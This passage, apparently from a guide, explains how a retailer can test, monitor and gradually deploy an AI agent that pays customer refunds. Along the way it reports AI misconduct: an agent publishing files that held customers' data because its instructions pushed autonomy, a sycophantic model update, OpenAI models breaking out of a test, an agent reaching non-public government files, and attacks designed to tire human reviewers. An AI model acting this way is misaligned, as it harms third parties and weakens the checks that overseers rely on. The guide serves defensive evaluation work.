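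With only 40 passes regraded, the judge's error rate among its passes could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%, which puts the true rate between about 72% and 89%. Regrading all 180 passes at three minutes each would take nine hours, which seems worthwhile before giving an agent access to the payment system. The evaluator can also plant a few bad replies, such as a cheerful promise of a refund that was never sent, to see whether the judge catches them.

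**Recording the conditions.** Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs results for the exact configuration that an organisation deploys. The record should therefore include:

- the dated model version, its settings and the scaffold version
- the full instructions, tool descriptions and payment limits
- the starting state of the test database and any internet access
- the judge's model and instructions, if the evaluator used one

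For example, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has an appendix on how CAISI set up the tests, and it separates CAISI's own results from those the developer reported. The retailer can likewise separate its own results from the vendor's.

### Where the standards stand

NIST has published several relevant drafts, but none contains a test that the retailer's agent can pass or fail. The closest is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, released as a draft on 30 January 2026. It explains how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results, and is meant for organisations that deploy or develop AI. NIST took comments until 31 March and appears not to have published a final version by late November.

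The draft focuses on what models can do. Princeton University urged NIST in a comment to make reliability a main objective as well. Even if NIST agrees, the guidance would still cover only automated benchmarks, and the retailer would have to test permissions and data access separately.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is broader and less finished. NIST plans to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, hold technical meetings and study what existing standards lack. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists deadlines in March and April for comments on agent security, barriers to adoption and agent identity. The identity work has since produced the ten principles published in October, but no standard for evaluating agents seems to have followed.

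NIST also plans control overlays for AI agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system, so it could help the retailer decide which controls its agent needs, but it wouldn't show how well the agent works. It is unclear how far the agent overlays have progressed, and the retailer shouldn't wait for them before running its own tests.

Two newer NIST drafts cover related subjects. The first, released on 9 November with comments open until 18 December, classifies attacks on agents and defences against them (NIST, 2026). It may help the retailer and its outside testers use the same words for the same attack. The second, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), followed on 24 November. Uplift is the help that a system gives a person beyond what they could already do, which matters little for a support agent. "SI" stands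 for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI, according to Biometric Update. Anyone searching for the latest NIST guidance should try both terms.

A vendor can follow all of these drafts and still have an agent that pays forbidden refunds. If the vendor claims in its sales material to comply with a NIST standard for agent evaluation, the evaluator should ask for the document's number and check whether the document is final.

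### Evidence behind a score

For any public score that influenced the choice, the evaluator should be able to name the benchmark's version, the scaffold and who ran the test, and explain how known errors could have affected the result. If the vendor changed the scaffold after the test, the evaluator should treat the score as evidence about the model only.

A colleague should be able to pick any case in the private test set and see the email it came from, the written outcome and why that outcome is right. The evaluator should also be able to show that the agent couldn't find the answer in the test records and that nobody who worked on the agent had seen the held-back cases, and to say how often people overturned the automated judge's decisions.

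The best way to show that a score is reproducible is to have a colleague rerun the evaluation. The evaluator gives the colleague the written record and the test files, and the colleague sets up the agent on another machine without help. At a success rate of about 90%, a difference of two or three points between the two scores is not a concern. A difference of ten points probably means that the record omits something the result depends on, and the team should find it before anyone relies on the score.

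## Testing again after the model or the agent changes

The retailer's test results are for a dated model version in a particular scaffold, with its own instructions, tools and memory. Pan and colleagues treat such evidence as valid only while these conditions stay materially the same. The conditions usually change before long, so the security team has to notice when they do, work out which results no longer hold, and find out whether the agent has got worse.

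### What can change, and whether the customer can see it

Behaviour drift, a change in how an agent acts over time, can happen even when nobody at the retailer has touched the agent.

| What changes | Example | Can the retailer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider points a general model name at a newer version | Only from an announcement, unless the agent uses a dated version |
| Serving | The provider moves requests to different servers or software | Usually not |
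| Model settings | An engineer shortens the model's reasoning to save money | Yes |
| Instructions or scaffold | A manager adds "resolve every case in one reply" | Yes, if staff record their edits |
| Tools and their descriptions | The parcel company rewrites a tool | The description, but not the code behind it |
| Memory | Notes from 60,000 cases build up over six months | Only by inspecting it |
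| Input | The retailer starts selling furniture | Yes, if somebody tells the security team |

A scaffold can affect how safely an agent acts as well as how well it scores. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tasks that contained a safety risk, and counted a task as harmful if the agent caused verified harm in any of four runs. The model GLM-5.3 caused harm in 28% of tasks with a minimal scaffold and 77% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, although it did equally well on harmless versions of the tasks with either scaffold. The scaffolds sent the model different settings as well as different instructions, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

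One run suggests how instructions can contribute, though. Codex tells the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". When a user asked an agent to make some internal files public, the model's reasoning included that this would expose customers' data and raised the option of pausing, but then cited the instruction to work autonomously, and the agent published the files. In another run, the same model with the same instructions stopped. At the retailer, a harmless-looking edit such as "resolve every case in one reply" could make the agent less likely to hand an unclear refund to an employee.

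### Three well-known changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved a lot on the same task. But GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts.

Critics objected that some of the measured changes were in format, not ability. For example, both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code, and a program with stray marks around it won't run even if the code is correct. The objection is fair as a point about the models' ability, but format changes can still break an agent. If the support agent writes a correct $64 refund request in a format the scaffold can't read, the customer doesn't get her money. Format faults are usually easier to repair than losses of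 ability, so it helps to count them separately.

A provider can also release an update and then withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In those three days, the support agent would handle about 1,000 cases, and a model that tries to please angry people might well approve more of their refund requests. Willison (2025) notes in *2nd May 2025* that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch, all under the same name.

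The third case involved no new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a drop in Claude's quality between August and early September to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model. Once a request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too, so one customer could get many bad answers while another got none.

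InfoQ (2025) reports that the faults looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced fixes for all the reported issues on 12 September, more than a month after the first complaints. A retailer that waited for the provider's notice would have handled over 10,000 cases in the meantime.

### What 2026 studies found in newer versions

A new version can give safer answers and still take more unsafe actions. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested GPT-5.2 and its successor, GPT-5.3. The newer model failed checks on its written answers less often in all four subject areas where both models gave enough usable answers. But it made unsafe tool calls in 16.8% of 400 scenarios, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2. A retailer that compared only the emails the two models drafted would have chosen the model that made more unsafe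 tool calls. OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 for coding agents, and Verma and colleagues suggest that it may be readier to use tools in general. They were testing their own guardrail product and benefit from showing that agents need one, but that interest doesn't obviously favour either OpenAI model.

Other updates make agents much safer. Feng and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 on 719 matched task and scaffold combinations. In 227 of them, the older model caused harm in at least one of four runs and the newer one in none. The reverse happened in only seven. The two models ran with different settings, which may account for part of the gain, and four clean runs don't prove that a task is safe. Still, a retailer that refused every update would have kept the less safe model. A retailer considering the update would also want to know whether any of the seven new failures involved tasks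 like its own.

Updated models often fail tasks that the older version solved, even when average accuracy improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates within families of small open models, and all five updates raised average accuracy. On one set of programming problems, the older models solved between 121 and 296, and the newer models failed 17 to 40 of those. No single signal reliably predicted which answers would break. The signals also require access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial providers don't have. The practical way to find the new failures is to rerun the test cases on the updated model.

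Asking the new model whether it will follow the rules doesn't help. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, loaded the same role description and memory onto three models and put each under pressure to break workplace rules. In all 5,760 runs, the model first committed strongly to complying. Gemma actually complied in 97.1% of its runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM was within the variation between repeated runs, but both differed measurably from Gemma.

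These tests used multiple-choice decisions and swaps between different companies' models, so the differences are weak evidence of how much an ordinary upgrade would change an agent's behavior. The retailer will probably find it more useful that the role description and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. Instructions that the retailer has spent months refining may have no effect on the next model. The format of memory may matter too. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray in which records with fixed fields transferred reliably to a new model, while compressed free-text notes shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points. That's another reason for the retailer to store refund dates and amounts in fixed fields instead of prose.

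### Pinning a model version

Version pinning ties an agent to one dated model version instead of a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. The retailer can then choose when to switch, and keep the old version running while the team tests the new one.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) suggests that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. It compared tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface in August and October 2025, under a model name that doesn't fix the version. In August, the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour, such as flattery, as good behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. A different team ran the August tests, so differences in method could have contributed, but GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates.

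Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a dated version of GPT-4o served as the evaluator in an experiment on self-adapting agents. With the same protocol, the effect being studied was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and absent from all eight in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI silently updated the model, but this is an outside inference, and a change in how the model was served might have had the same effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. A judge model can evidently drift as well as an agent, so the retailer should regrade a few old replies whenever the scores change.

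The larger limit of pinning is that it can only delay a migration, because providers retire old versions. Suppose the provider announces that the retailer's version will stop working in 90 days. If testing takes 30 days and a gradual release takes another 30, the retailer has to start within 30 days, or sooner if it wants the old version as a fallback after the release. The agent's owner should subscribe to retirement notices and record the retirement date.

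### Deciding what triggers a retest

A written list of changes that trigger retesting saves the team from arguing about each one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a regression suite, a fixed set of test tasks, whenever the provider, model version, instructions, search ranking or document collection changes. For an agent, the list also needs to include changes to its tools, credentials and memory.

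| Trigger | What to test first |
|---|---|
| New model version or settings | Regression suite, hidden-instruction attacks, tool faults |
| Edited instructions or scaffold | The same, plus retries and the limit on tool calls |
| New or changed tool or credential | Forbidden calls made directly to that tool, then the cases that use it |
| Changed memory or document index | Marker records, then cases from returning customers |
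| New kind of customer email | New test cases of that kind |
| No known change | A few fixed cases every day |

The payment system's $200 limit doesn't depend on the model, so testers need only check it quickly when the model version changes. If the agent gets a new refund credential, they need to try the full set of forbidden refunds again, even if the model is the same.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a reason to retest an agent when its model's reasoning is shortened, even though the change may look minor. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse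 as the harmful share rose. Ordinary provider updates are much milder than this, but passing tests with reasoning on doesn't establish that an agent would pass them with reasoning off.

The daily cases are meant to catch changes that the retailer can't see. Suppose the retailer runs 40 cases each morning, the agent normally succeeds in 95% of them, and six or more failures set off an alarm. If the runs are independent, a false alarm would occur about once in ten weeks. If the success rate dropped to 80%, the alarm would have an 84% chance of going off on the first morning. If it dropped to 90%, the alarm would go off on only about one morning in five, so a small decline could take several days to detect.

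*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the agent is suspended as soon as the provider releases a new model version and reinstated only after it passes validation again. For the retailer, a three-day suspension would leave staff about 1,000 emails to handle. Suspension seems excessive if the agent is still on its pinned version and nothing else has changed. It makes more sense if the provider has already replaced the model or the daily cases suddenly start to fail.

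### Running the old and new versions side by side

The regression suite should contain ordinary cases and every serious failure found so far, including those from live use. The retailer can start with its 200 held-back cases, as long as the people who adjust the agent still don't see them. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set to the fixed one for each retest. For the retailer, that could be 50 of last month's emails, which would include the first complaints about furniture.

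The evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same cases in the same week, with the same tools and starting records, because a tool or the provider's servers may have changed since the old version was last tested. Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the evaluator runs the unchanged version twice to see how much the results differ by chance.

A simple first measure, also from *RADE*, is the share of requests for which the two versions choose different types of outcome. At the retailer, the types might be paying, refusing, asking a question and handing the case to an employee. Suppose two runs of the old version differ in 8 of 200 cases (4%), while the new version differs from the old in 26 (13%). Chance probably explains some of the 26 differences, but not all. Some of the changes may be improvements, so a person has to read them.

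This measure misses a refund that changes from $64 to $46, because both are payments, so the evaluator must still check amounts, recipients and final records against the written outcomes. The wording of an apology can vary, and the *Risk-based test framework* likewise checks for broken constraints instead of identical text.

The evaluator should also compare how often the two versions refuse requests or hand cases over. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of chat models, found that newer GPT and Claude versions refused far less often by default, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

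**Comparing traces.** Two versions can reach the same final records through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. If the old version looks up the order, pays the refund and sends the email, while the new one sends the email before paying, the sequences differ by two substitutions out of three actions, a distance of 2/3. Both versions still pay $64 and send one email.

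That difference would matter the next time a payment failed. A large distance isn't always bad, since the new version might have added an identity check. The evaluator can use the distances to decide which traces to read first.

### When 190 successes become 180

Suppose the old version handles 190 of 200 cases correctly and the new one handles 180. The success rate has fallen from 95% to 90%, which would mean 500 more mishandled cases a month if the drop held for real mail. The standard test for two independent proportions gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that if the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

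Many teams treat anything above 0.05 as "no significant difference" and go ahead. That would be a mistake here. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about zero to ten points, so the results are compatible with no decline and also with 1,000 more mishandled cases a month. With 200 cases per version, a real fall from 95% to 90% would produce a significant result only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the evaluator needs about 430 independent runs per version:

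n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Like repeated runs, paraphrases don't add independent cases, so Kaplan counts all paraphrases of a question as one unit.

Running both versions on the same cases is more informative because the test can ignore cases whose results didn't change. If the number of passed cases fell from 190 to 180 because the new version broke 12 and fixed 2, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence of a decline. If it instead broke 20 and fixed 10, the total would fall by the same amount, but the probability would be about 10%.

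A better rule than "no significant difference" is to decide in advance how large a fall in the success rate the retailer could accept, then approve the new version only if the confidence interval rules out a larger fall. If the limit is three points, 200 cases per version are too few, because even if both versions succeeded in 190, the ordinary interval would include a fall of about four points.

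The overall rate can also hide where the extra failures are. Kaplan found that a single score across all his tests missed the drift because the drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. If all ten extra failures at the retailer were among the 30 test cases where the policy forbids a refund, the agent would pay about 167 more forbidden refunds a month. The person approving the update should see that figure, whatever the overall p-value is.

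### Cost, and which tests to run first

Staff time costs more than model calls. If a run costs $0.10, then 430 runs of each version cost $86. But the retailer has only 200 held-back cases, so it would need to write 230 more, which would take about 77 hours of staff time if two employees each spent ten minutes on every case. The retailer can reuse the cases for later updates, which makes the expense easier to justify for an agent that pays out money.

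It makes sense to start with quick tests that can end the evaluation early. Running 20 ordinary cases will show whether the new version still writes tool requests that the scaffold can read. It may not, since in the small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy*, one Claude version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. If most of the 20 cases fail for such a reason, there's no point in running hundreds more until somebody has fixed the problem.

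The next tests cover the failures that would do the most harm, such as forbidden refunds, double payments and the disclosure of another customer's address, along with the hidden-instruction attacks. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends running these attack tests automatically whenever the model is updated, the instructions change or the agent is reconfigured. Specialists then investigate meaningful differences instead of repeating every test by hand. Attacks written for one model are a poor test of another, so a major model change also calls for a day or two of new attacks.

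The full comparison comes last. Wang suggests continuous adversarial testing for agents with sensitive data or access to production systems, and periodic sampling for lower-risk ones. On that basis, a version of the support agent that only drafts replies might be tested on the first 20 cases and a sample of the rest. The agent that pays refunds should go through the full comparison for every new model version. If the only change is a corrected typo in its instructions, the quick tests and the most serious cases are probably enough.

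### Releasing to a few customers and keeping a way back

Before the new version acts on any real case, the retailer can run it on copies of this week's complaint emails, with its tools connected to a fake payment system and mail server. This is often called a shadow run. The new version can't pay customers or promise them anything during the run, but the model provider still receives their data.

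The retailer can then give the new version 5% of cases, or about 17 a day. It should assign cases by customer rather than by email, so that nobody's complaint passes back and forth between versions. The two versions also need separate copies of memory, or the old one could act on a bad note written by the new one.

A small release limits the damage but is a slow way to measure a small decline. After a week, the new version would have handled about 117 cases. If its true error rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, the retailer would expect about 12 errors instead of 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Collecting 430 cases would take almost four weeks, and someone would have to check each result. The first week is more useful for finding obvious faults, such as a new version that refunds everybody. With a temporary limit of $50 and one refund per case, refunding all 117 cases would cost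 at most $5,850.

The team should decide before the release what would make it return to the old version. The retailer might do so after any payment to the wrong person, or if the new version's average refund per case is 30% higher than the old version's over the same days. Comparing the same days matters because a busy week before Christmas affects both versions.

To be able to switch back, the retailer has to keep a record of the old model's name and the matching scaffold, instructions, tool descriptions, settings and memory, since instructions rewritten for the new model may not suit the old one. It should practise the switch in the test copy and time it. It also needs a list of the cases the new version handled, to find any refunds or emails that need correcting.

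Once the provider retires the old version, the retailer needs another fallback, such as a second model that has passed the same tests or a mode in which the agent only drafts replies. This fallback would also help if a fault in the provider's servers affected every available version.

### Showing that the approval still holds

The evaluator should be able to name the exact configuration running today and show that it matches the one that passed. If it doesn't, a change log should show what changed, when, who approved it and which tests followed. For anything the retailer can't see, such as the provider's servers, the evaluator should be able to produce the daily results and explain how large a decline they would probably reveal.

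For the latest model update, a colleague should be able to pick any case whose result changed and see the traces from both versions, the reason for the difference, and what was decided about it. The evaluator should be able to show how much the old version's results varied between repeated runs, how many independent cases the comparison used, and the largest fall in the success rate that the results can't rule out. Reporting "no significant difference" isn't enough, because it doesn't give that last figure.

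Finally, the evaluator should be able to switch the test copy back to the previous version while the colleague watches, then complete an ordinary $64 refund. The evaluator should also know the date the provider will retire that version and what the retailer will fall back on after that.

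## Deciding whether and how to deploy

In the private test, the retailer's agent had an estimated success rate of about 93%, but it granted 9 of the 30 refunds that the policy forbids. Whether those results are good enough depends on what the agent is allowed to do without review.

### Setting thresholds before the test

As with the pass marks for reliability, the retailer should write down its thresholds for approval before the final test.

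Some failures should block approval however good the average results are. Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint. At the retailer, the blocking failures include disclosing another customer's data, paying someone who didn't place the order, and deleting records. If one happens even once in testing, the agent stays out of use until an enforced control prevents it and the evaluator has confirmed this with a direct call. The control is needed even if none of these failures occurs in testing.

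For failures that cost only money, the retailer can set a budget. Suppose it decides that it can lose up to $7,500 a month to wrong refunds. The payment system already checks amounts and allows one refund per item, so most of the remaining wrong refunds are ones the policy forbids. With only 30 test cases, the share of these that the agent grants could plausibly be as high as 48% rather than 30%, and a cautious team uses the higher figure. If 300 of the 500 forbidden requests a month are for more than $50, the possible losses are:

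| Size of forbidden request | Requests a month | Average refund | Granted at 48% | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 200 | $30 | 96 | $2,880 |
| $50 to $200 | 300 | $110 | 144 | $15,840 |
| Total | 500 | | 240 | $18,720 |

An agent that pays up to $200 without review could therefore lose more than twice the budget. To stay within $7,500, it would have to grant no more than 19% of forbidden requests. With a $50 limit, it could grant every small forbidden request and lose only $6,000. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability as autonomy increases, and the retailer can use a budget like this to set the requirement for each level of autonomy.

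### Four levels of autonomy

| Level | What the support agent does | Evidence that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Finds the order and summarises the case for an employee | Marker records never reach another customer's case; the provider's data retention is acceptable |
| Drafts | Also writes a reply and proposes a refund, which an employee sends or changes | Staff find the drafts useful and catch most errors planted in them |
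| Limited actions | Replies and pays refunds up to $50 alone; asks for approval above that | The systems refuse forbidden calls; losses fit the budget at the pessimistic end of the interval; staff have timed a full stop |
| Full autonomy | Pays refunds up to $200 alone | The same tests at the higher limit, plus several months of live results |

The lower levels are safer but save less work. If an employee spends two minutes on each draft, 10,000 cases a month take 333 hours, more than two full-time jobs. Drafting is still a good way to start, because it shows how the agent handles real mail before it can pay anyone.

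The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) supports this gradual approach in its July advice, which it issued after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It recommends increasing autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". It also advises organisations to set approval points for higher-risk activities and explicit limits on what the agent can plan and carry out, and to be able to halt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions. The advice doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for each increase in autonomy, so the retailer still needs its own thresholds.

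Organizations should also be able to reduce an agent's autonomy. In the joint guidance of May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to roll back an agent's autonomy and access after failures. If the agent pays a stranger or discloses an address, the retailer could return it to drafting the same day.

### When human approval limits harm

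Human approval is most useful when an action is harmful or hard to reverse and the reviewer can see what makes it wrong and has enough time to check. The joint guidance advises organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. At the retailer, the payment system should hold every refund above $50 until an employee approves it, whether or not the agent asks for approval.

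Suppose 30% of cases involve a refund above $50. Staff would have to make 3,000 approvals a month, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each and cost $2,500 at $25 an hour. The retailer would also have to recalculate its daily cap, because it assumed fewer refunds when it set the cap.

The small refunds could use up $2,880 of the loss budget, leaving $4,620 for wrong refunds that staff approve. That covers 42 refunds at $110 each. If the agent proposes 144 wrong refunds, staff have to reject at least 102 of them, or 71%, to stay within the budget.

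It isn't obvious that they would. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 people approve or deny 960 actions proposed by an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send a file to that auditor, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices. Each participant used one of four approval screens:

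| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

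Reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe requests with the first screen and about 76% with the last. The retailer needs them to stop 71%. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from rearranging that information could have been due to chance.

The participants were unpaid volunteers judging invented cases, so the percentages are only a rough guide. At the retailer, perhaps one request in 20 would be wrong rather than one in two, which could make reviewers less watchful, though its staff know the refund policy. In practice, the approver should see the customer's own words, the item's price, any earlier refunds and the relevant policy rule, taken from the records rather than the agent's summary.

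A recent incident shows why a short description isn't enough. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. A user who approved "book the class" would not have known about the other customer. The directorate still recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect third parties.

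### Approval by habit

Even a well-designed approval screen may work less well as people review more requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

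The agents' code may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They think habit is the more likely explanation because reviewers wrote fewer comments, but reviewers would also do that if they found less to correct.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval of every action, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

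Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users of its coding agent stop paying close attention after enough prompts. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that this rises to over 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions. The newsletter also reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would approve about 95% of requests if 95% were harmless.

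A better test is to plant wrong requests and count how many the reviewers catch. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, did this with experts. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more of the large errors than the small ones, but seldom changed their own ratings afterwards. At the retailer, a planted request counts as caught only if the employee blocks the refund.

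The retailer could plant 120 wrong requests over two months of drafting, using test orders that pay nobody. If staff block 96 of them (80%), the plausible range for their true block rate is about 72% to 86%, and the low end is just above the 71% threshold. If they block 48 of 60 in a single month, the percentage is the same but the range starts at 68%, so the retailer would have to keep testing.

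The time log is a warning sign that is easier to check. If staff finish 3,000 approvals in 14 hours instead of 100 hours, they are spending about 17 seconds on each. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from approving, which would rule out an employee whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly.

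### The case for moving beyond human approval

Several security executives have argued that human approval can't last. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud says people are too slow to respond to attacks by agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, says her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour and most on automated ones it can prove over time. PayPal has already removed people from some defensive decisions. In August, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) applied the same argument to companies that will soon run thousands of agents.

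DeSouza's point about speed matters little for the retailer, because a customer can wait an hour for $120. Smith's point is harder to answer, because reviewers approve so many unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden actions without human review. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. They built both the software and the test, but the result is still a good reason to automate any rule a program can check.

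Others at the same conference disagreed. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx told IT Brew that many organisations aren't mature enough to let AI control their security, and David Boda of Nationwide Building Society wouldn't let an agent lead his defences today.

Security teams can require human approval for some of an agent's actions rather than all or none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, and lists alternatives such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts. Microsoft sells agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but fewer requests would also give reviewers more time for each one. The paper also reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out. For example, a fraudster could wear a reviewer down with dozens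 of plausible $55 claims before submitting a false one for $190.

Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggests deciding when to reduce human oversight by logging the agent's decisions and measuring how often an employee would have made the same ones. The employee should decide before seeing the agent's answer, or the agreement rate will look too high. The retailer also needs a separate agreement rate for forbidden requests. If these make up 5% of cases, an agent that grants them all could still agree with staff 95% of the time.

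### The approval and its conditions

Based on these findings, the retailer should start by limiting the agent to drafting rather than give it full autonomy. If staff pass the planted-request test, the retailer could let the agent reply to customers and pay refunds of up to $50 on its own, while employees approve the rest. If unreviewed refunds normally total $2,000 a day, the retailer could cap them at $3,000 a day and have someone check the total daily.

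Before raising the limit to $200, the retailer should require all of the following:

- The agent grants no more than 18 of 150 new forbidden requests, which puts the plausible maximum at about 18%, just under the 19% threshold.
- Three months pass without a failure of the kind that blocks approval.
- The payment system passes the forbidden-call tests again at the new limit.

Meeting these conditions would save the 100 hours of approvals. The retailer could first raise the limit to $100, which would save some of that time at less risk.

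The written decision should be specific enough for someone who missed the meeting to enforce it. It should record:

- **Versions tested:** the dated model version, scaffold, instructions, tools and payment limits.
- **Results with uncertainty:** for example, "granted 9 of 30 forbidden refunds; plausible range 17% to 48%".
- **Untested risks:** perhaps emails in Spanish, attacks by outside specialists, and what the model provider does with stored data.
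- **Owner:** a named person with the authority to stop the agent and responsibility for its losses, such as the head of customer service.
- **How to stop it:** who halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels queued refunds, and how long this took in the last test.
- **Expiry:** 90 days, the retirement of the model version or any change that triggers a retest, whichever comes first.

Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, asks for named owners of identity, authorisation, enforcement and logging, since different teams often run them. The deployment decision should also specify who will inform outsiders of an incident. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June. Services Australia wasn't notified until 10 September, 12 weeks later.

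### Questioning a vendor

When the vendor runs the whole agent and won't let the retailer test it, the evaluator has to ask for evidence that would be hard to produce if the vendor's claims were false.

| Vendor's claim | What to ask for | An answer that settles little |
|---|---|---|
| "It is 99% accurate" | The number of independent cases, who judged them, and the traces of the worst failures | One percentage from one run |
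| "It resists prompt injection" | Who attacked which version, how many times, and with what goals | "We block known attacks" |
| "A person approves risky actions" | Who defines "risky", how many requests each reviewer handles an hour, and how many planted errors they catch | A demonstration of the approval screen |
| "It has only the access it needs" | The authorisation record for one real action, and a forbidden call refused during a live demonstration | A written access policy |
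| "You can switch it off instantly" | The date of the last test and the time of the last action after the stop, including queued ones | A picture of the off switch |

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can improve a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures, and that a good score can become an excuse for deploying too early. The evaluator should therefore choose which case or trace to see, rather than accept one the vendor prepared. A vendor may have good reasons to withhold other customers' data, but it can still run cases invented by the retailer while the evaluator watches.

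Even then, the retailer controls its own payment and order systems. It can issue the vendor a credential that allows refunds only up to $50, once per item, and test it first. It can also make its order system release only the records for the current case. A false claim about the agent's accuracy could then still cost the retailer money, but only up to limits it has tested. If the vendor says its product needs broader access and can't show how it prevents misuse, the retailer should either limit the agent to writing drafts using invented or redacted data, or refuse it.

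## Who on the team needs which skills

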